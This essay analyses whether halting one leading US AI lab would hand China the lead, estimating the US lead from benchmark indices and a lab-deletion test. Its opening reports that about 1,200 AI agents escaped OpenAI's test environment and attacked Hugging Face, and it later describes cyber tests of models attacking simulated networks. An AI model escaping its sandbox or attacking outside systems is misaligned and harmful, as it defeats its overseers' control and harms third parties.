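# Would halting one leading US AI lab shift the balance between the United States and China?

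## The claim and the terms needed to test it

The most capable AI systems come from a small group of companies, nearly all of them in the United States or China. The American companies are ahead, by a little over half a year on most estimates. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the environment where OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing them. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for hosting and sharing AI models, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. Other labs then reported their own incidents. Calls to slow or stop AI development grew louder, and so did the usual reply that China will not stop, so an American halt would give China the lead.

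That reply usually concerns a halt across the whole country. Halting one leading company while its American rivals keep working may set the United States back by a different amount. How much depends on which activity stops, for how long, and what one means by the balance between the two countries.

### Who makes the claim, and about what

David Sacks, a technology investor and formerly President Trump's "AI czar", gave the best-known version of the reply in June 2026. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. "So really, every month counts." A year earlier, he had estimated the lead at three to six months, as Alper reported for Reuters. By his figures the lead had grown, but both were estimates he gave at public appearances, not measurements.

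On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Asked about this the next day, Trump said that the United States leads China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, warned on CNN the same day that "China will overlap us" if the government begins to regulate AI (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later, Johnson ruled out a moratorium because "then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

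These remarks were about the AI industry as a whole, not a halt of one company. Sacks opposed "an FDA for AI", a national regulator modelled on the agency that approves medicines. Johnson opposed a moratorium on AI development in general. Trump was answering a question about the industry, and at a summit in Shenzhen in November he extended his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", in the wording of Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

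Two of the three, however, said they supported companies slowing down by choice. "If they want to slow it down, they should," Johnson told the same reporters. Sacks wrote to Amodei on X, "I support your decision to be responsible", and told him to stop pretending that he needed anyone's permission, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Trump's administration had gone further in June, when it banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks.

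China gains the same from an idle American lab whether the company or the government orders the halt. If a month of one lab's work were decisive, a voluntary halt should have worried these men as much as a compulsory one, and they showed no sign that it did. Their reaction is limited evidence, though, because a politician can respect a company's right to slow down and still believe that doing so would harm the country, and Sacks plainly suspected Amodei's motives.

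80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on AI risk, questions Sacks's consistency on other grounds. As AI czar, he pushed to loosen restrictions on chip sales abroad, and the New York Times found that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he shaped policy. Sacks says ethics officials signed off. His holdings are a reason to check his numbers, but they don't affect whether the numbers are right.

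The single-company version of the claim therefore has to be built from these premises, and they support a fairly strong one. The United States leads by months, and at a given moment one lab may account for a good part of that lead. If that lab stopped, the country would have to rely on its second-best. Chinese labs would carry on, since Beijing has rejected any slowdown, as The Straits Times notes. If AI systems soon do most of the research on their own successors, a lead lost for a few months may never be regained. The halt might also add little safety, because Chinese models could have advanced hacking abilities within six months, as Sacks predicted in Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*. A government power to order shutdowns could even make companies less ambitious about safety. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns in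 Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that they might do only what the official requirements demand instead of competing to be safer.

The main weakness of this version is that the halted lab's American rivals keep working. Suppose the US lead is seven months, meaning that American models reached the level of today's best Chinese models seven months ago, and that the best other American lab trails the halted one by two months (the runner-up gap). Even if the halted lab never trained another model, the lead would shrink towards 7 − 2 = 5 months and stay there for as long as the runner-up kept its pace relative to China. In a national slowdown, the runner-up would slow too, so the lead could keep shrinking. If the halted lab was not in front to begin with, halting it need not shrink the lead at all.

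Another difference supports the claim, and people who dismiss the China argument tend to miss it. Chinese labs learn much from American models, so some analysts doubt that even a national slowdown would forfeit the lead. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment compares the two industries to a speedboat and the water skier behind it, and The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) builds on his analogy to argue that China would have to slow down as well. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* likewise concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think. But if only one lab halted, Chinese labs could still learn from the other American labs, so this reassuring argument, like the alarming one, doesn't transfer well from a national slowdown to a single lab.

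### Labs, chips and copying

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models as capable, or nearly as capable, as the best available. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. In China, the leading developers include technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the company behind TikTok), and younger firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai).

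Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that companies need to train AI models and run them for customers. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute the previous one took. A lab that gives up a large share of its compute therefore falls back less in capability than that share suggests, as ChinaTalk points out.

Export controls are US rules that restrict selling advanced chips, chip-making tools and some other technology abroad. 80,000 Hours credits them with much of the American advantage in making chips. A Chinese company that may not buy these chips can still rent them in a foreign data centre. In November 2026 the Commerce Department acted against this with a licensing rule for data-centre operators in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI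 industry*.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters (the numbers set during training), so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. Most leading Chinese AI companies publish their best models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to theirs over the internet. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have copies, so only a model that stays on its developer's servers can be reliably withdrawn from the market.

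Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer puts millions of questions to the stronger model, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind. Drafting includes distillation and every other way a follower gains from the leader's work, such as through methods the leader has already proved, training data that gets cheaper within months, and leaked ideas.

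### Three kinds of halt

A training halt stops a lab from building new models but leaves its existing ones in use. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, but ChatGPT stayed online.

In a release delay, the lab keeps building but holds the new model back from customers. If a lab finishes a model in March and sells it in September, after six months of safety tests, its own engineers have had the model since March. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI already often keep their most capable models in-house for months without any outside order.

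An access halt, such as the June ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, withdraws models that customers already use, though development may continue.

A company can impose any of these on itself, and it runs less legal risk by acting alone than by coordinating with competitors. According to Holland & Knight, the antitrust risk lies in agreements among competitors, which a court could treat as a pact to restrict output. Amodei thinks voluntary action by a single company would not be enough, so he wants the industry to move together.

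A regulator's powers are less clear. The United States has no single comprehensive federal law on AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains, so the administration used export-control law for the June ban. According to Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on "super intelligence", has said that the administration would likely do so again to a company that does not cooperate. The administration also has a framework for new models, which was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system, and a slow licence amounts to a release delay.

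The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July, would make the power explicit by letting the Department of Homeland Security issue emergency orders to one company at a time. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, officials could first tell the company to limit access, cut the model's computing power or disable one capability, and could order a suspension or full shutdown if the danger warranted it. Nearly all of these measures concern models in service, so the bill mainly covers access halts. It would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in compute to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

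The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents inside structured testing, and that the breach began in a test involving a model OpenAI had not released. The bill was still in committee in late November.

A court could also stop a lab by granting an injunction to an injured party or a government agency. The Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Sacks reminded Amodei that AI companies face heavy product liability if their models enable a damaging cyberattack.

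### What "the balance" can mean

Most people who speak of the balance mean which country's best AI model is better at reasoning, coding or science. "Best" could mean the best model on sale or the best in existence, which may not have been released. Delaying a release holds back the model on sale but doesn't make the lab's unreleased model any worse.

The gap between the two countries is wider in compute than in models. TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models* reports that after Sacks gave his estimate of three to six months in 2025, the White House clarified that he meant only models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. A lab that stops training can still use its chips to run existing models. If it rents the chips, their owner can rent them to another customer.

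Adoption, at home and abroad, is a contest over who uses whose AI. China's position in it is stronger than test scores suggest. The bank JPMorgan judges that the United States leads in capability while China competes on "cost, openness and distribution", in an analysis quoted in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. Xi Jinping has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, which The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) presents as an alternative to costly Western systems. American companies still have far more users. 80,000 Hours reports that ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and that ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. An access halt affects adoption directly, because businesses that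 lose their AI service will quickly look for another.

Military use means the AI that armed forces and intelligence agencies have already deployed. It depends as much on contracts, security clearances and years of integration with older systems as on the quality of the model. An army that has built its planning software around one supplier would suffer if it lost access, even if a rival's model were just as good. Closing a lab with no defence customers could leave military use unchanged.

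A halt can change one of these without changing the others. Two weeks without access to a popular model may cost its maker customers, but the country still has the same best model and the same number of chips. A year-long training halt at the leading lab has roughly the opposite effect. Customers keep the product they have, and the damage appears later, when the models the lab would have built are missing. So "China would take the lead" is too vague to test until the speaker says which lead they mean.

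An assessment of a particular halt has to start with the size of the US lead, because a two-year lead could absorb almost any stoppage and a two-week lead almost none. The next step is to establish how much of that lead depends on the halted lab, given how far behind the runner-up is and whether other American companies could take over the lab's chips, staff and customers. The assessment can then consider what Chinese labs would gain in users and time, and what they would lose if a model they had been learning from disappeared or stopped improving. The length of the halt comes last, because whether three months is long or short depends on the other answers.

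## How far ahead the United States is

The US lead described so far is a backward-looking gap, measured back to an earlier American result. Analysts also use a forward-looking gap, the time Chinese labs will need to reach the level of today's American models. Claims that China is seven months behind nearly always refer to the backward-looking gap, because it depends only on past releases. The forward-looking gap is a forecast. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), it depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI speeds up its own development.

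The two figures would match if both countries improved at the same steady pace, but in practice they can differ widely. When Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 put the backward-looking gap at about five months. But Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview in April, and based on the trend of the best Chinese models, he expected them to match it only in March 2027, eleven months after its launch. Mythos Preview did not affect the backward-looking figure because it was so far above K3.

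### A common scale, and why the gap jumps

Comparing models that different companies released at different times requires a single scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. The ECI uses item response theory, a method from exam statistics, and treats models like pupils taking an exam. Examiners use the method to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of the questions together, from the same set of answers.

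CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the simplest version. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When capability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best reproduce the observed scores. Epoch AI also gives each benchmark a slope that reflects how sharply its scores separate strong models from weak ones. A model gains little from doing well on tests that nearly every model passes, and analysts can compare models that took different tests.

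On this scale, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024. The best score has since risen by about 14 to 15 points a year, so a one-point lead now equals a little under a month of progress. Before the acceleration it equaled nearly twice that, so a lead can shrink in months while staying the same in points.

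Labs release models every few weeks or months, so each country's best score rises in steps, and the gap between them jumps each time. OpenAI's o3 reached 146.8 in April 2025. A little over three months later, in July, Alibaba came close with a Qwen3 model at 145.3. Later models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek did no better, so at the start of December the best Chinese score was still only about level with o3's from seven and a half months earlier. Fitting a trend line to each country's best models smooths out these jumps, but it can also hide a real change of pace, as scaling01 concedes.

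Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, every leading model was American and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The estimated gap for Qwen3 is slightly below that minimum, which is unsurprising because its score has a margin of about three points either way. The 14-month gap probably dates from the time of GPT-4, which led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI.

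Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. The four-month figure measures how recently closed models were at the open models' current level. It understates how much open models still have to improve to catch up, because gaining eight points takes nearly seven months at the usual rate of growth.

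### From DeepSeek R1 to DeepSeek V4

The American lead over China grew during 2025, although DeepSeek's R1 had convinced many people in January that China had caught up. According to 80,000 Hours, DeepSeek claimed to have trained R1 for just $6 million, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. R1 came close to the American models, scoring 139.3 on the ECI against 141.0 for o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model released eleven days later. But over the rest of the year the best Chinese score rose by only six points, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0 in November. That same month, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model to date, though still behind the leading American ones.

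The measured gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models depended on who chose the tests. DeepSeek reported that V4 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI tested the model in April 2026 and found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held-out sets, whose tasks the developers were very unlikely to have trained on.

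V4 scored nearly as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the familiar tests, with 90% against 96% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The gap was wider on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, where V4 scored 44% against 78%. Overall, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead on CAISI's scale. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high.

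CAISI seems unlikely to have deliberately chosen tests that favour American models, even though it belongs to a government that would like to be ahead. It committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to rule out a faulty set-up. Giving the five fields equal weight is still a judgement, and a customer who only wants code would weight them differently.

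### Kimi K3 and the claim that the gap had closed

Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 and revived the argument over the US lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both only weeks old, in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued in a report entitled "China has caught up in frontier AI" that K3 had overturned the usual view that China was six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

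Fedasiuk had a point about some kinds of work. K3 was among the leading models at designing web pages and at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which is useful for AI research itself. In Moonshot's own results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks (multi-step jobs done with software tools). None of the 35 tested cybersecurity or long documents, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics among them.

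The size of the gap depends on the index used. scaling01 calculated that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On the ECI, he calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, or 6.1 by the trend lines. He regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness because agents and short coding problems make up 58% of it. The ECI includes harder tests such as FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, on which K3 scored below a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2. The ECI figure is therefore more relevant to whether one country can do things the other can't.

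Cybersecurity is the best-tested field outside ordinary benchmarks, and K3 was well behind in it. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart (CAISI) had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a second test, models had to produce working attacks on the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest models took full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 in none.

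Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from a month earlier, had been the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. In the same tests, it reached only step 11 of the network attack and scored 24% on the browser test, against K3's 32%. So the Chinese labs were improving quickly from a low position. The Decoder reports that UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in this field, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The joint assessment was preliminary and did not include a new estimate of the gap in months.

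The case for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max rests more on impressions. NDTV covered it together with K3 and quoted Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, who said that catching up once took ten months and now takes four, but he was talking about open models in general. Qwen 3.8 Max has no score on a common scale, so it doesn't change the estimate either way.

### The autumn of 2026

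For a while, Chinese and American models' scores kept converging. In August, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points below Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In October, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the best Chinese model trailed by 3% on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions and puzzles, down from 15% earlier in the year. That model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's best, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). However, a percentage gap on one benchmark can't be converted into a lead in months, and only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

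Moonshot then announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. The model scored 55 on a revised Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, observed that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier before. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), so the gain didn't require a new and larger base model.

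Within weeks, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and Artificial Analysis changed its method again, adding tests such as one for how often a model makes things up. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives the new scores as 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for K3.1 Pro, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Part of that 18-point gap comes from the new model and part from the new method, but the published totals don't show how much each contributed. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind on 4 December, perhaps because it used American models other than Fable 5.2 for the comparison.

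K3.1 Pro was still the best Chinese model on that index in early December. Alibaba has also released Qwen 4, but only as a paid service, without publishing the weights, and users received it coolly, according to Tom's Hardware. Zhipu had planned GLM-5.5 for November but may not launch it until 2027, and EconoTimes reports that Moonshot's next release could come a year or more after its last. Every month without a better Chinese model adds a month to the backward-looking gap.

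The late-2026 estimates of a US lead of "up to nine months" are projections, and nobody has measured a nine-month gap. Tom's Hardware started from a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open models were three to six months behind. It then reasoned that tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation would widen the gap. The same article cites an Epoch AI report that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months, across dozens of tests. The widest range comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which put China 3 to 12 months behind in a report that appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

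### Which way the estimates err

Release dates hide part of the American lead. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company launched it. Scaling01 thinks that the more thorough safety testing at American labs could add another month to the gap. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, uses release dates and Artificial Analysis scores to put the gap in spring 2026 at under two months, because Kimi K2.6 had outscored the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6. Its estimate rises to about six months when Mythos is counted from the day Anthropic had it internally.

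That larger correction assumes that Moonshot released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it, which outsiders can't check. Chinese labs have started to hold work back too. Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. Adding about a month for internal use seems reasonable, but adding more would be guesswork.

Tuning models to benchmarks also makes the lead look smaller than it is, at least on public tests. *GLM-5.3*, from the newsletter Interconnects, describes the practice as standard across the industry and says many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. American labs do it too, but this only partly cancels the effect, because a follower has more benchmarks to catch up on. Interconnects also judges the model GLM-5.3 to be probably narrower than the top American models. The best evidence is still DeepSeek V4,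 which is two months behind on its maker's tests and eight months behind on CAISI's. One model isn't enough to show how much to correct estimates in general, but it is a good reason to prefer estimates that include unpublished tests.

At least one practice has the opposite effect. For the cyber tests, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. This is the right way to compare the two countries' capabilities, but it overstates what an ordinary customer gets, since the public versions have their safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

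The lead matters less to many buyers than you would expect from any of these figures. Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build the same online coffee shop, and most of the sites worked fully. Building it cost $48.99 with Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model, although its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem. DW describes this as a Chinese strategy of "good enough" technology.

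American companies can match these prices. OpenAI's budget model built the coffee shop for $4.35, and Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same per word as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Cheap Chinese models can win customers from American labs even if the gap in capability stays the same, so market share is a poor measure of the US lead in capability.

### A working range

| Source | Models or period | Basis | Months behind |
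|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to end of 2025 | ECI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks, two held out | About 8 |
| UK AISI, in The Decoder | Open models, before the K3 tests | Cyber tests | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 (trend: 6.1) |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 (trend: 2.9) |
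| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Epoch AI report | 6 to 7 |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | Dozens of tests | 6.5 |
| Tom's Hardware | Late 2026 onwards | Projection | Up to 9 |

A fair estimate of the US lead at the end of 2026 is four to nine months, with a working figure of seven, or eight to nine points on the ECI. The range excludes the Artificial Analysis figures for K3 because that index gives so much weight to the tasks Chinese labs have concentrated on. No stronger Chinese model had come out by early December, so the true lead is more likely to be above seven months than below.

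The evidence that the United States is ahead is firm, since even the least favourable estimate puts its lead above zero. The middle of the range is fairly reliable, but less so than the agreement between sources suggests, because they rely on many of the same benchmarks and on public release dates. The highest and lowest estimates are uncertain, since the gap went from about eight months with DeepSeek V4 to about five with Kimi K3 in a single summer, and the two figures come from different methods. None of the methods behind these estimates could detect a change of two or three weeks.

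## Whether other American labs would fill the gap

Several companies together produce the seven-month US lead. The scores used to estimate that lead can also be used to roughly estimate how much of it would be lost if one company dropped out.

### The deletion test

The test uses Epoch AI's table of models, which lists their makers, release dates and ECI scores. For a chosen date, it compares the highest score any American model had reached by then with the highest American score that remains after removing every model from the lab in question. The difference is the runner-up gap in points. At 14 to 15 points a year, each point equals about 25 days. The drop would have lasted until another American lab matched the removed score, so the test also finds that date.

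The simplest case is June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on the 9th and it took first place with a score of 162.5. Without Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro would have kept first place with the 161.7 it scored in April. The frontier would have been 0.8 points lower, which is a little under three weeks of progress. It would have stayed slightly lower for twelve weeks, because no other American lab passed Fable 5 until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Even the 0.8-point drop may not be real, because each score has a margin of error of about three points either way.

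In September OpenAI led with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167, while the best model from any other American lab scored 165. Two points correspond to 1.6 to 1.7 months, which is how far the country would have fallen back without OpenAI. Because the scores are rounded, the true difference could be anywhere from one point to three, or from just under a month to two and a half months. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 soon passed OpenAI on the Artificial Analysis index.

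Losing the leading lab looks much worse in January 2025, when OpenAI's o1 led the index with 142.7. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, and it scored 139.7 (139.3 in an earlier edition of the index). The best model from any other American lab, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, came out a day later and scored 136.2. Without OpenAI, the American frontier would have been 6.5 points lower, a setback of more than five months, and R1 might have led every American model. It would have kept that lead for five weeks, until Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February with a score of 141.8 (141.6 in the earlier edition).

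The scores support only "may have", because the margins of error for R1 and the Google model overlap. Five weeks may also be an overestimate. xAI's Grok 3 scored within a point of R1, and although the table dates it to April, an earlier version of the table from Epoch AI says it was published on 17 February.

A more serious flaw in the January case is that R1 followed OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024, which showed other labs that the approach worked. Removing OpenAI's models from the comparison while keeping R1 assumes that DeepSeek would have built the same model by the same date without that example. DeepSeek might have done so eventually, but it seems unlikely to have done so by 20 January. The case is therefore better evidence that one lab once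 supplied most of the American lead than that China would have taken the lead without it.

Two other dates are worth adding to these three cases, because losing OpenAI would have cost more then than in September 2026.

| Date | Lab deleted | Top American score, before and after | Fall in months | Best Chinese score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2025 | OpenAI | 142.7 → 136.2 | 5.2 to 5.6 | 139.7 |
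| 6 November 2025 | OpenAI | 150.3 → 146.9 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 146.1 |
| 24 April 2026 | OpenAI | 161.7 → 155.9 | 4.6 to 5.0 | 151.0 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | 162.5 → 161.7 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 153.6 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | 167 → 165 | 1.6 to 1.7 | 157.3 or more |

When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, the best American model without OpenAI would have been Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored less than a point higher. That near-tie would have lasted twelve days, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro put the United States seven points ahead. In the earlier edition of the scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led Kimi K2 Thinking by about two points.

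The April 2026 figure for the runner-up gap is probably too high because the table omits Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which launched that month and was far stronger than the second-placed Claude model. Including it would have made the gap much smaller and might even have put Anthropic in front.

The US lead over China can also be recalculated with one lab's models left out. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 157.3 when it came out on 16 July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had been the first American model to pass that score, 4.4 months earlier. Without OpenAI, the first would have been Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the US lead would shrink to 1.6 months, or to 3.3 months if Mythos Preview counts from its launch in April. Leaving out Anthropic instead keeps the lead at 4.4 months, because OpenAI's model passed the score first.

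Losing OpenAI would have set the United States back by between several weeks and five months, depending on the date. Even so, removing any single American lab would not have put a Chinese model in front on any day between 24 February 2025 and early August 2026.

The test is also harsher than most halts because it removes existing models, which only an access halt does. If OpenAI had stopped training in September 2026, Astra would still have been available, and the American frontier would have stayed at 167 while the runner-up closed the two-point gap. The loss from such a halt starts at zero and grows towards the runner-up gap as time passes without the new models OpenAI would have built.

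### How often first place changes

GPT-4 held first place for a year, which left the United States unusually dependent on one company. The next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. From February 2024 to June 2026, a new model took first place 17 times, and the median model stayed there for about seven weeks.

These 17 changes make the race look more even than it was. In eight of them, OpenAI overtook its own previous model. First place passed from one company to another in the other nine, and OpenAI held it for about 80% of the period. Google's two spells in first place lasted 16 and 23 days. Anthropic's two completed spells lasted 40 and 84 days, and its third began with Fable 5. A halt on a randomly chosen day would therefore probably have set the country back only if it hit OpenAI.

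The time rivals took to catch up is a better measure of how replaceable OpenAI was. Another American lab passed o1 after 104 days, GPT-5 after 103 and GPT-5.5 Pro after 47. Passing o3 took seven months, although Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after twelve weeks. These intervals run between release dates, so they don't account for models that a lab has kept in-house.

Amodei describes the race in much the same way, writing that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He had a reason to make the race sound close, because he was explaining why a six-week delay at his own company was a real sacrifice, but the table supports his claim.

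### How methods spread between labs

Rivals catch up within months partly because good ideas spread between companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists three ways this happens: researchers gossip, they change jobs, and they reconstruct a rival's method from what it has made public. After the first runner broke four minutes for the mile, others soon did too. Similarly, a lab that sees a rival succeed can put its effort into a problem it knows has a solution.

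Other teams have sometimes followed a leading lab's advances quickly. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. After OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, several labs built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power for training.

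Copying still takes time. Even a lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need a new training run, and Epoch AI uses three months as a plausible length for one. The lab would also need to run experiments to find out which details matter, and experiments use most of the compute that AI labs buy. The delays of 103 and 104 days in the ECI table are about as long as one training run. That may be a coincidence, since rivals also work on the same ideas independently and some of their runs must have already been under way.

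Epoch AI was writing about labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute, which includes most Chinese labs, and it doubts that copying can make up for such a shortage. Copying should help an American runner-up more, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all pay for the experiments and the training run once they know the method.

The spread of methods also exposes a weakness in the deletion test. The runner-up's score in September 2026 reflects years of learning from OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped, its rivals would keep what they had learned but get no new ideas from it, so they might improve a little more slowly. This would matter little in a halt of a few weeks but could matter over a year, especially if the halted lab usually found new methods first, as OpenAI did with reasoning models.

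### What moves to rivals and what stays behind

Customers can move fastest. A developer can switch to another supplier in a few hours, though it can take months if the model is built deep into a company's software. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) says that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Most of what the company loses goes to other American companies, so the country keeps most of the revenue and investment. Rivals might also be able to rent the halted lab's chips.

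Researchers switch labs more slowly than customers do, and in a short halt they may not switch at all. When Anthropic delayed the training of its next model in late 2026, it kept its staff, gave them other work and continued smaller experiments. BusinessToday's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that dozens of people had already moved from its training and inference teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and that the company was shifting well over 100 in that direction.

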